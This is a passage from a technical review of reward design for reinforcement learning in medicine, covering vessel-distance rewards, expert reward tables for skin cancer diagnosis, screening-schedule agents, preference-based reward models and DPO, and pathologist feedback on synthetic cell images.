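Clinical knowledge can improve a reward by giving a better measure of distance. A guidewire in a curved vessel may have to move away from its target temporarily, and a reward based on straight-line distance penalises this. In *A Prior Knowledge-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation Training*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead measured distance along the vessels, using a flat projection of a simulated liver-vein model. After 27,000 training iterations, the agent with the straight-line reward succeeded in none of 50 trials, while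 the agent with the vessel-distance reward succeeded in 98%. Simplifying the state description and including the last three observations raised this to 100% and reduced the average number of steps from 64 to 58.

The reward combined a small penalty for every step, a fixed reward or penalty depending on whether the distance fell, and a bonus for getting closer than ever before. It was not potential-based, but the bonus cannot encourage moving back and forth, because the agent doesn't earn it again for returning to a distance it has already reached.

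The difference between 0% and 98% is too large to be chance variation between trials, but Yang and colleagues tested one vessel model with one target and do not report repeated training runs. They also give no learning curves, so the result shows which reward worked within the training budget but not how much it sped up learning. In a flat projection, crossing vessels can look connected, which could create false shortcuts in more complicated anatomy.

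*Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data* (2026) reports another ablation, which added reward terms one at a time for an endoscope in a model colon. A reward for pointing along the colon improved alignment, and a stability term reduced oscillation. The best overall result came after a penalty for each step was added. Because the ablation added the terms in a single order, it does not show what each would contribute alone. It also measured navigation quality rather than learning speed.

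A second distance can also add anatomical knowledge to the reward. In *Enhanced detection of fetal pose in 3D MRI by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent looking for a joint earns one reward for approaching the joint and another for approaching the limb it belongs to. Because the joint lies on the limb, both distances are zero at the joint, so the limb reward does not change the target. Giving the limb reward more weight keeps the agent closer to the limb, where it can learn more about the anatomy, but makes training harder.

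In *Adaptive k-space Radial Sampling for Cardiac MRI with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent chooses which measurements a scanner takes next. Its reward combines improvements in the whole image and in the heart region, and the heart can receive more weight as the scan goes on. When the weights change, a gain and a later loss of the same size no longer cancel, so the total reward can depend on the order of improvements as well as on the final image.

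### Judging progress from the image

Since a robot cannot measure its distance to the target view on a new patient, an image-quality score could serve as the potential instead. In the bladder coaching study, the agent earned 0.8 for every step on an image rated 4 out of 5. If the same score were a potential, the agent would earn 0.32 for improving from a rating of 2 to 4, at a discount of 0.9, and lose 0.08 for each step it stayed at 4. It would then have less reason to linger on an image that is merely good.

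A score is useful for shaping only if it rises gradually as the probe approaches the target. *EchoACE* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a real heart scan, a view classifier's confidence barely changed until the probe reached the target view. Using that confidence as the potential would make the shaping reward almost as sparse as the original reward. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress images so that the distance between two compressed images reflects how far the probe moved between them, counting a 10° rotation as about 17 mm of movement. Two sonographers with more than ten years of experience recorded 356 scans of 178 people. The researchers trained the network on 256 of these scans and tested it on 72 scans of other people.

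In the test scans, the rank correlation between image distance and probe distance was 0.93, compared with 0.43 for the best existing model. The negative of the image distance could therefore be a good potential. However, the researchers compared images from the same scan, so the network had a target image from the same person. A robot would not have that image before finding the view. The researchers also have not yet trained an agent with this reward. *Action-Conditioned World Model for Goal Plane Guidance in Robotic Neck Ultrasound* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a network predicts the next image and the agent earns a reward if the prediction is closer to the target plane.

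Clinicians may want to revise a potential after watching an agent train. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change over time, so clinicians can make such revisions as long as the potential at every ending remains zero.

### Limits on force

A limit on probe force has to go in the task reward rather than the potential. If the best policy under the original reward presses too hard, it will still be the best policy after a potential-based bonus is added. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid task, for example, lowering the potential of squares next to the lava did not reduce early deaths (56.3%, compared with 53.3% without the change).

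*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) describes such a change for simulated thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot from an artery in the brain. In recorded demonstrations, the force at the guidewire's tip never exceeded 0.80 newtons, so the researchers penalised the agent whenever the force exceeded 0.85 newtons. The agent needs the force measurement only during training, because the measurement is part of the reward and not the state. The threshold is based on the demonstrators' behaviour, so it may be lower than the force a vessel can withstand.

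## Reward tables: experts put values on diagnostic errors

A diagnostic agent can make many kinds of mistakes, and some do far more harm than others. A reward table lets experts put a value on each. Each row is a true condition, each column is a decision, and each cell holds the reward or penalty for that combination. Barata and colleagues tested this approach on skin cancer diagnosis, using tables written by dermatologists.

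The starting point was a supervised network trained on 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions. It gives a probability for each of seven diagnoses: two cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma), one precancerous condition (actinic keratosis, grouped with a very early carcinoma) and four benign conditions, including ordinary moles (nevi). On 1,511 test images from six countries, the network's sensitivity for melanoma was 61.4%, so it missed nearly four in ten cases of the skin cancer with the highest mortality.

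Three dermatologists on the research team then agreed on a reward table in which the value of a right or wrong diagnosis depended on the type of cancer. The researchers used the table to train a small Q-network that chooses a diagnosis from the supervised network's image features and probabilities. During training, the program used the stored diagnosis to find the reward for each of the Q-network's answers in the table, so the dermatologists did not judge any answers themselves.

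The next image does not depend on the answer to the current one, so the value of an answer is simply its expected reward from the table plus a constant:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid s)\,R(d,a) + \text{constant}$$

Here $P(d \mid s)$ is the probability of condition $d$ given the image, and $R(d,a)$ is the table's value for answer $a$ when the condition is $d$. The constant stands for all future images and is the same for every answer. This probably explains why Barata and colleagues found that episode length hardly mattered.

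Suppose a table gives 1 point for a correct diagnosis, −1 for calling a nevus a melanoma and −5 for calling a melanoma a nevus. If a lesion has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and is otherwise a nevus, the answer "nevus" has an expected reward of −0.8 and "melanoma" has −0.4. The agent answers "melanoma", although "nevus" is more likely to be right.

### What the agent gained and lost

The agent identified 136 of the 171 melanomas (a sensitivity of 79.5%), compared with 105 for the supervised network. Most of the gain came from melanomas that the network had classified as nevi. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma rose from 79.6% to 87.1%, or from 74 to 81 of 93 cases.

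Barata and colleagues report that average accuracy also rose slightly, from 77.8% to 79.2%. This appears to be an average over the seven diagnoses, which gives a rare condition as much weight as nevi. But the total number of misclassified images rose from 298 to 333. The agent correctly named 38 more cancers but got about 73 more of the other lesions wrong, nearly two extra errors for each cancer gained. That may well be a worthwhile trade-off, and it is the kind the table was meant to produce.

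The agent's predictions were also less certain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when one diagnosis has all the probability and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Median entropy rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits over all images, and from 1.13 to 1.81 bits over the images that each model got wrong. Barata and colleagues interpret this as reduced overconfidence. However, entropy rose more over all images than over the wrong ones, so high entropy became a weaker sign of an error. The size of the change may also be partly arbitrary, because a Q-network produces expected rewards, which a program must convert into probabilities. With softmax, the usual conversion, doubling every entry in the table would make the agent appear more confident without changing its answers.

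### Dermatologists working with the model

In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed test images and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, treat locally or excise each lesion. They first answered alone and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Measure | Unaided | With the supervised model | With the reinforcement learning model |
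|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 62.4 | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Best management, all lesions | 57.4 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Best management, melanoma | 70.1 | 73.4 | 86.4 |

Some of the improvement could come from looking at an image twice, but this applies equally to both models. The evidence that the reinforcement learning model helped more is strongest for melanoma, where the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity do not overlap (61.3–77.0% and 77.7–89.0%). For correct diagnoses overall, the intervals for the two improvements overlap.

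The mix of images favoured a model that tends to diagnose cancer. Each batch of ten contained two melanomas, a basal cell carcinoma and an actinic keratosis, so 40% of the lesions were cancerous or precancerous, compared with 20% in the full test set. This tendency would produce more false alarms for each cancer found in settings where most lesions are harmless. The scoring also treated dismissal as the only best choice for a benign lesion, so dermatologists lost credit if they chose to monitor a benign mole they were unsure about.

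### From a reward table to a threshold

These results show that the dermatologists' values improved on a classifier that ignored them, but not that reinforcement learning was needed to apply them. For a single decision, there is a simpler way. Suppose a doctor can only excise or dismiss a lesion, and experts have written this table:

| True condition | Excise | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +4 | −15 |
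| Benign | −1 | 0 |

If the probability of cancer is $p$, the expected rewards are

$$E(\text{excise}) = 4p - (1-p), \qquad E(\text{dismiss}) = -15p$$

At a probability of 3%, excising is worth −0.85 and dismissing −0.45, so the doctor should dismiss the lesion. At 10%, the values are −0.50 and −1.50, so she should excise it. At 5%, both are worth −0.75. This is the threshold, and the general formula is

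$$t = \frac{r_{TN} - r_{FP}}{(r_{TN} - r_{FP}) + (r_{TP} - r_{FN})}$$

where $r_{TP}$ and $r_{FN}$ are the rewards for excising and dismissing a cancer, and $r_{FP}$ and $r_{TN}$ are those for excising and dismissing a benign lesion. In the example, the right decision is worth 19 points more than the wrong one if the lesion is cancer and 1 point more if it is benign, so $t = 1/(1+19)$, or 5%.

The calculation goes back to work by Pauker and Kassirer in the 1970s. Lee and Wu (2016) point out in *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* that a decision based on the four values is the same as one based on the single threshold. Doubling every entry, or adding 10 points to both entries in the same row, leaves the threshold unchanged. Experts therefore only have to agree on one ratio, here 19 to 1. If they later decide that a missed cancer is only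 9 times as bad as a needless excision, the threshold moves to 10%. Applying the new threshold takes no training, whereas the Q-network would have to learn again from the new table.

Adding monitoring as a third option creates a second threshold. Suppose monitoring a lesion is worth −3 if it is cancer, because treatment comes later, and −0.2 if it is benign. Monitoring then beats dismissal above a cancer probability of 1.6%, and excision beats monitoring above 10.3%. Between those thresholds the doctor should monitor, including at 5%, where excision and dismissal are equally good. With more conditions and treatments, a program can still find the best decision without reinforcement learning, by multiplying the probabilities by the table and picking the decision with the highest expected reward. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* calls such a choice the "Bayes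 action".

All of this requires well-calibrated probabilities, which means that of 100 lesions given a 5% chance of cancer, about five are cancer. If a network predicts 2% when the true figure is 8%, a 5% threshold dismisses lesions that the experts would want excised. An agent that trains on rewards can partly correct for this, because its rewards depend on what lesions with a given score turned out to be. But a developer can also correct the probabilities using labelled images and keep the threshold.

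Barata and colleagues' supervised network was probably not well calibrated, because its training gave rare diagnoses extra weight. If nevi were six times as common as melanomas and the weights fully offset this imbalance, the network would give a lesion with a true 10% chance of melanoma a probability of about 40%. A doctor who applied her usual threshold for excision would then remove more lesions than she intended.

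### Ten experts' thresholds against their rewards

Barata and colleagues compared reward tables with thresholds. They asked 12 dermatologists experienced in treating skin tumours for both, and ten gave complete answers. A third, "naïve" model chose the treatment that matched the most probable diagnosis.

With only dismissal and excision available, the two ways of using the experts' values performed about equally well, as the algebra predicts. The naïve model excised 68.4% of melanomas, compared with an average of 85.4% using the experts' thresholds and 82.5% using agents trained on their rewards. The last two differ by about five melanomas out of 171, which could be due to chance (P = 0.11). For all malignant lesions, including the precancerous ones, the figures were 78.2%, 88.9% and 88.0%. A threshold only changes the cutoff applied to the same classifier's output, so excising more cancers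 also meant excising more benign lesions.

When the researchers added the option of local treatment, such as a cream, which is best for actinic keratosis, the threshold model mismanaged the fewest malignant lesions. Of 307 such lesions, it mismanaged 5.2% (about 16), compared with 13.4% (about 41) for the agent and 21.8% (about 67) for the naïve model. The threshold model checked for melanoma first, then for any malignancy, and only then for less dangerous conditions. This order favours treatment, and a count of mismanaged malignant lesions leaves out benign lesions that were treated unnecessarily. The result therefore does not show which model best balanced the two kinds of error.

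The two models may also have used different values. In this test, each used the median of the ten experts' answers for each entry in the reward table. Suppose three experts score a missed cancer and a needless excision as −10 and −1, −20 and −10, and −100 and −5. With zero for correct decisions, their tables imply thresholds of 9%, 33% and 5%, with a median of 9%. But the medians of the entries are −20 and −5, which imply a threshold of 20%. A table built this way can represent a preference that none of the experts holds, particularly if they score on different scales.

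### Whole patients as episodes

In the third comparison, each episode covered all the recorded lesions of one patient. The test included 524 people from Vienna with 7,375 lesions, nearly all of them moles (nevi). The 55 melanomas were all at a very early stage and hard to tell from moles. Short-term monitoring is an acceptable second choice for such melanomas, and the experts gave it only a moderate penalty.

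| Model | Melanomas excised, of 55 | Patients with more than three benign lesions excised, of 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 5 | 2 |
| Median expert thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest expert thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 23 |

Lowering the thresholds found more melanomas but put many more patients through repeated needless surgery. The agent found more melanomas than the low-threshold model and put fewer patients through such surgery, so it must have been better at telling which lesions were suspicious, not just using a different threshold.

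The agent had two advantages. First, the researchers trained and tested it on this group of patients by cross-validation, so for each test it had learned from other patients in the same group, whereas the supervised network behind the thresholds had trained only on the original image collection. Second, the agent received each lesion's features divided by the average for that patient, which makes an unusual mole stand out. Dermatologists also look for moles that differ from the patient's others. In Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues' *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (2023), doctors gave this difference as a reason for 124 of 603 biopsies.

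Planning over the whole patient probably contributed less. The rewards depended only on each lesion's diagnosis and treatment, and excising one mole does not change another's diagnosis, so choosing the best action for each lesion separately also gives the highest total reward for the patient. A fairer test would have retrained the supervised network on the same patients, let it compare moles in the same way, and then applied the thresholds.

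The agent also chose to monitor 3,045 benign lesions (41.6% of them), almost six per patient. It monitored 11 more melanomas as well, leaving 10 that it neither excised nor monitored. Barata and colleagues say that this matches how experts look after high-risk patients. The treating dermatologists had selected most of these lesions for monitoring, so the agent's plan might involve less follow-up than the patients actually had. For people at ordinary risk, the same policy could fill clinics with return visits. This can happen because a small penalty for monitoring a benign lesion makes monitoring the best choice over a wide range of probabilities, as in the worked example with three options.

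### Whose values the table contains

All the values in the study came from dermatologists. A press release from MedUni Vienna, *Skin cancer diagnosis* (2023), describes the tables as covering the consequences from both the physician's and the patient's perspective. But the paper lists the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation and proposes that doctors and patients write future tables together. A dermatologist can estimate how much a patient would mind a scar or a year of worry about a mole, but this varies between patients.

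Specialists also differ from one another. Marchetti and colleagues treat melanoma probabilities from 2% to 20% as relevant thresholds for biopsy. A 2% threshold implies that one missed melanoma is as bad as 49 unnecessary biopsies, and a 20% threshold implies that it is as bad as 4. The five dermatologists who contributed most of the lesions in their study performed between 1.9 and 16.9 biopsies for each melanoma found, although they all diagnosed 1.5 to 1.8 melanomas per 100 clinic visits. Skill or patient mix may explain part of that gap, but some of it probably reflects how readily each dermatologist biopsies.

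In Barata and colleagues' binary test, the experts' own thresholds gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.7–96.0% for the share of melanomas excised, compared with 75.7–89.3% for agents trained on their rewards. The choice of expert therefore seems to have mattered more when experts stated thresholds than when they set rewards. An expert with consistent views would state the threshold her rewards imply, but people may find it hard to think in small probabilities. In Marchetti and colleagues' study, 16% of the lesions were melanomas, but dermatologists estimated an average risk of 20%, and 24% after seeing an AI model's output.

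*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* suggests the easier question of how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten has a threshold of 10%. Patients could answer a question like this too, but easier wording doesn't remove all the difficulty. In interviews for *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, members of the public, general practitioners and dermatologists all said the line between benign and malignant was hard to set. Several suggested a middle group of lesions that would get a further assessment, much like the monitoring option.

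Measuring accuracy cannot determine which reward table is right. Barata and colleagues found that changing their original table made little difference or worsened the results. The small differences are unsurprising, since many tables lead to the same decisions. But whether results are worse depends on the values used to judge them. A table that accepts more missed melanomas in exchange for fewer operations will look worse when judged by sensitivity.

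Newer diagnostic models use unequal rewards, but clinicians don't necessarily set them. *Skin-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes images and text and learns to diagnose skin disease with GRPO, the method used to train MedSAM-Agent. One part of its reward is for telling malignant from benign lesions, and a program computes the reward from the stored diagnosis.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, trained a model to say whether a scan shows a particular finding or to refer the case. Their table deducts 4 points for a critical error, and they state that its values did not come from clinicians. They also tested five alternative tables, which shows how far the conclusions depend on the values. A model that referred every case would score above zero with their table. Developers can find such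 loopholes before training by calculating the score of a model that always gives the same answer.

### Screening schedules, where one decision affects the next

Reinforcement learning is more likely to be useful when one decision affects later ones. In breast screening, the date of the next mammogram determines when doctors next get new information and how long a growing tumour could go unseen. A threshold for today's decision accounts for these effects only if someone has already worked out the value of each screening interval.

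Yala and colleagues published a system for this problem, Tempo, in 2022. Another network, Mirai, estimates a woman's risk of cancer from her mammogram, and Tempo recommends when she should return, from six months to three years later in steps of six months. The code page for Yala's *Tempo* describes a reward with two parts:

$$R = \lambda_1 \times \text{early detection} - \lambda_2 \times \text{screening cost}$$

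Early detection is the number of months between the recommended mammogram and the date doctors diagnosed the cancer. It counts only if the recommended date falls after the woman's last clear mammogram. The cost is the average number of mammograms per year. Both come from hospital records, so no clinician gives feedback while the agent trains.

The clinician contributes the two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Suppose a clinic sets them to 0.9 and 0.1 and is considering a mammogram every six months instead of every year. The extra mammogram each year carries a penalty of 0.1. If it would catch a cancer six months earlier, the benefit is 5.4. Leaving later visits aside, the extra scan is worthwhile if the chance of such a cancer is above 1.9%. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is 4.2%.

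Tempo does not need retraining when these weights change, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of the skin cancer agent. The weights are an input to the policy, and training covers many combinations of them. For each possible return date, the network predicts the two parts of the reward separately, and the weights determine which date scores highest. The training method, envelope Q-learning, also uses what the network learns for one combination to improve its choices for others.

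The researchers trained Tempo on records from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on other patients there and at hospitals in Atlanta, Sweden and Taiwan. At the Karolinska hospital in Sweden, it detected cancers earlier than annual screening with 25% fewer mammograms, according to MIT News' *Seeing into the future*. At Massachusetts General, it recommended about one mammogram a year and detected cancers about four and a half months earlier than annual screening.

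These gains are simulated, because no one took the mammograms that Tempo recommended. The researchers had to assume that a scan can reveal a cancer up to 18 months before its diagnosis. Tempo still did better than current guidelines when they assumed 12 or 6 months, but real tumours vary in how early they become visible. Another network had to estimate the women's risk at dates when they had no scan. The cost term counts mammograms but not false alarms, so a schedule that led to many needless biopsies would be penalised only for its scans.

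Researchers have since applied Q-learning to lung screening. In *Reinforcement learning for individualized lung cancer screening schedules*, the agent uses a nodule's shape and the patient's smoking history to set the time to the next test, whereas current guidelines rely mainly on the nodule's size and density.

However, linked decisions do not always require reinforcement learning. *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds* (Brentnall, Atakpa and colleagues, 2023) sorts women into risk groups with different breast screening intervals. It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, to set the thresholds between groups so that the expected number of advanced cancers is as low as resources allow. A health service then has to state its budget instead of the value of detecting cancer a month earlier. With Tempo, someone still has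 to choose the weights, and Yala's lecture on the system, *Seeing into the Future* (2022), lists "preference elicitation" among the things it lacks.

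## Learning a reward from expert scores and comparisons

Experts who write a reward table have to state their values before training starts. They can instead judge what the agent produces, and a program can infer the reward from their judgements.

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, an early method of this kind, in 2009. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. The program trains a model to predict that signal from the state and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. TAMER does not add up later rewards, on the assumption that the person has already considered the consequences. *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* describes a case study in which Knox and colleagues taught a physical robot several behaviours from human feedback without changing the algorithm.

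People tend to praise an agent less as it improves. A sonographer might approve of a move that turns a black image into a blurred one on the first day and ignore the same move a week later. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, allows for this by treating the person's signal $f_t$ as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. The signal takes the place of $G_t - V(s_t)$ in the actor-critic update:

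$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Raina and colleagues coached their ultrasound robot with a different method from COACH. Both TAMER and COACH need a person to watch the agent as it acts. Most later studies instead collect judgements of stored outputs, which clinicians can give when it suits them.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reader's scores can drift over a long session, and one reader may give a 4 out of 5 where another would give a 3. *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* argues that absolute scores can be ambiguous and that people find it easier to choose between two options.

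A comparison does not say how good either output is, so developers need a model that turns many comparisons into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of an expert preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Burke and colleagues used the same formula to rank ultrasound images, with the order in time in place of an expert's choice. Here the reward model, a network with weights $\phi$, computes the scores. For an image $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, its loss is

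$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives tumour outline A a score of 1.2 and outline B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a radiologist will prefer A. The loss is 0.37 if she prefers A and 1.17 if she prefers B.

The size of the correction depends on how surprising the answer was. If training could adjust the two scores directly, with a step size of 1, choosing A would move each score by 0.31, to 1.51 and 0.09, and raise the predicted chance of preferring A to 81%. Choosing B would move each score by 0.69 in the opposite direction and lower that chance to 36%. In practice, training changes the network's weights, which also moves the scores of similar outlines, so a few thousand comparisons can provide a reward for outputs that no expert has judged.

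A reward model trained on comparisons predicts preferences from the differences between its scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The model can therefore rank two outlines without showing whether either is good enough to use. It also fits one set of scores to all experts. If half of them prefer a tight outline and half a generous one, the two outlines get equal scores, just as they would if every expert were indifferent.

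Such disagreement is common. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers' rankings in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition in reconstructing MRI scans from incomplete data, had concordances of only 0.457 and 0.386, where 1 is complete agreement. It also notes that some researchers have trained image-quality measures on radiologists' rankings. When readers agree this little, such a measure can accurately predict the rankings of the readers it was trained on, even though other readers would often have ranked the images differently.

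### Using the reward without straying too far

Once the reward model is ready, the developer can train a policy to produce outputs with high scores. Like a reward learned from demonstrations, a reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those in its training data, and the policy can exploit its errors. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

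$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that kept the coached ultrasound robot close to its corrections, but here it keeps the policy close to its own starting point. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

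If the original model produced only the two earlier outlines, equally often, and A scores 0.8 higher than B, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ produces A 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A more than 99.9% of the time. The best policy also depends on how often the original model produced each outline. If it produced B ten times as often as A, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ would still produce B 82% of the time, despite its lower score.

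An output such as a text or an outline is a series of discrete choices, so developers cannot directly backpropagate the reward's gradient through it. They usually use a policy-gradient method instead, with the reward model's score as the return.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, reaches the same goal without a reward model or trial and error. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

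$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would be very hard to compute, but it is the same for every output from the same image, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. Putting the result into the loss for comparisons gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

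where $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's current probability and its original one. Training is now ordinary supervised learning on pairs of outputs. The policy acts as its own reward model, and an output's implied reward is higher the more likely it has become since training began.

Suppose the original model gave outlines A and B a probability of 20% each, and the radiologist preferred A. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises A to 30% and lowers B to 10%, A's probability has tripled relative to B's. With $\beta = 1$, the implied chance of preferring A is then 75%, and the loss falls to 0.29. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chance is only 53%, so training continues to raise A's probability relative to B's.

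The loss depends only on the relative change. If A falls to 10% and B to 2%, the ratio of A to B has risen fivefold and the loss is 0.18, lower than before, even though the preferred outline has become less likely. The lost probability has moved to outputs that the radiologist never compared. DPO also learns only from the pairs it is given, whereas a policy trained against a reward model can try new outputs and receive a score for each. Developers of language models, including those that write radiology reports, often accept these drawbacks because DPO is much simpler to run.

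### A pathologist's marks on synthetic cells

The most complete example in this area of a reward learned from a real expert's scores comes from image generation. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) wanted to make synthetic pictures of bone-marrow cells that other researchers could use to train classifiers without access to patients' images. They used 128 real images of each of 16 cell types to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Given the name of a cell type, the model produced a 64 × 64-pixel image.

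Many of the images looked real but were biologically wrong. For example, some red blood cells were not red enough, and some neutrophils had a nucleus of the wrong shape. Standard measures of image quality did not detect these errors, and there were too many kinds to write a rule for each.

An expert pathologist checked 3,936 synthetic cell images against a set of criteria. These covered the size of the cell, the shape and size of its nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the colour of the cytoplasm, the pattern of the chromatin (the packed DNA), and any granules or other inclusions. The pathologist marked an image as implausible if it broke any of these criteria, without recording which. This saved time, but a slightly dark cell and one with a badly misshapen nucleus received the same mark.

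The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the marks from the image and the cell type. Because each mark was a separate yes or no, they minimised the squared error of the predictions instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. They also added real images with randomly chosen cell types, labelled as plausible only if the type was correct. This trained the reward model to reject realistic images that showed the wrong cell type.

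The last step fine-tuned the generator with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[w(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] - \beta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$ for cell type $c$, and $w$ is the image's predicted plausibility. (The paper codes implausible images as 1, but the loss works as intended only if a higher weight means a more plausible image.) An image with a weight of 0.9 has nine times as much influence as one with a weight of 0.1. The second term continues the ordinary training on real images and, like a KL penalty, stops the generator from changing too freely.

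This reward-weighted likelihood is related to reinforcement learning because its first term has the same form as the policy-gradient update, with predicted plausibility in place of the return. Unlike a policy-gradient method, which generates new outputs after each update, this loss averages over a stored set of synthetic images. It also has no negative rewards. An image with a weight near 0 hardly affects the generator, whereas a reward of −1 would push the generator away from that image.

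As the paper defines the loss, the stored set is the set the pathologist marked, so the researchers could have used the marks themselves as weights. They do not report whether the reward model did better than the marks. A reward model is more clearly useful when it scores images that nobody has examined.

### Plausibility and usefulness

The researchers tested the fine-tuned model by generating 400 images with it and 400 with the original model, each set containing 25 images of each cell type. An expert judged 21% of the original model's images and 75% of the fine-tuned model's images to be plausible. The share of plausible images rose for every cell type, but by different amounts. After fine-tuning, all 25 basophils were plausible, but only 10 of the 25 monocytes were.

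A generator could score highly by producing the same few good cells repeatedly. Sun and colleagues checked for this by measuring coverage, the share of real images that have a similar synthetic one. Coverage rose from 57.0% to 84.6%, so the images had become more varied as well as more plausible.

They also trained classifiers on each set of images and tested them on 32 real images of each cell type. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a type's cells that the classifier finds with how often it is correct when it assigns that type.

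| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, reward model trained on the pathologist's marks alone | 71.8 |
| Synthetic, reward model also trained on real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked only whether an image matched its cell type. This feedback added 3 points, while the pathologist's marks alone added 11.5, so the pathologist supplied knowledge not in the labels. The full method closed about four fifths of the gap to real images. Using just a tenth of the marks, or roughly 390 images, still produced a clear improvement.

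The pathologist also taught the generator to distinguish band neutrophils, which have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, from segmented neutrophils, whose nucleus has several lobes. The original labels did not separate the two, though a high share of band cells can signal acute infection. After this training, a classifier told them apart with 71.9% accuracy. The published figures are consistent with a test on equal numbers of each, where guessing would give 50%, so the distinction was learned only in part.

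### Why the starting point moved from 38% to 21%

While giving feedback, the pathologist accepted 1,484 of the 3,936 images, or 38%. In the evaluation, only 21% of images from the generator before fine-tuning passed. The table shows the percentage of plausible images for some cell types.

| Cell type | Before fine-tuning, at feedback | Before fine-tuning, at evaluation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
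| Mast cell | 34 | 40 | 92 |
| Basophil | 14 | 16 | 100 |
| Monocyte | 32 | 12 | 40 |
| Myelocyte | 51 | 8 | 56 |
| Polychromatophilic erythrocyte | 55 | 20 | 76 |
| All 16 types | 38 | 21 | 75 |

The mix of cell types does not explain the fall. The evaluation had equal numbers of each type, but weighting the earlier marks the same way only lowers the figure from 38% to 37%. Chance does not explain it either, because the fall is more than six times the standard error, which is about 2.4 percentage points for 400 images.

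The expert may have become stricter between the two sessions, or a second expert may have done the evaluation; Sun and colleagues do not say. A generally stricter standard should have lowered the figure for every cell type, but it stayed the same or rose for five of the 16. The figures are rough, with only 25 images per type, but the pattern fits better with an evaluator who judged particular cells differently, such as myelocytes. The two sets of images could also have come from slightly different versions or settings of the generator.

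The evaluator may also have seen both sets together and found the original images worse by comparison, or known which generator produced each image. The paper does not describe any blinding. In either case, the rise from 21% to 75% would overstate the improvement. If the evaluator was equally strict with both sets, more than 75% of the new images would probably have passed by the earlier standard. The classifier results are better evidence that the images improved, because they do not depend on anyone judging plausibility during the evaluation.

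### Who judges synthetic images

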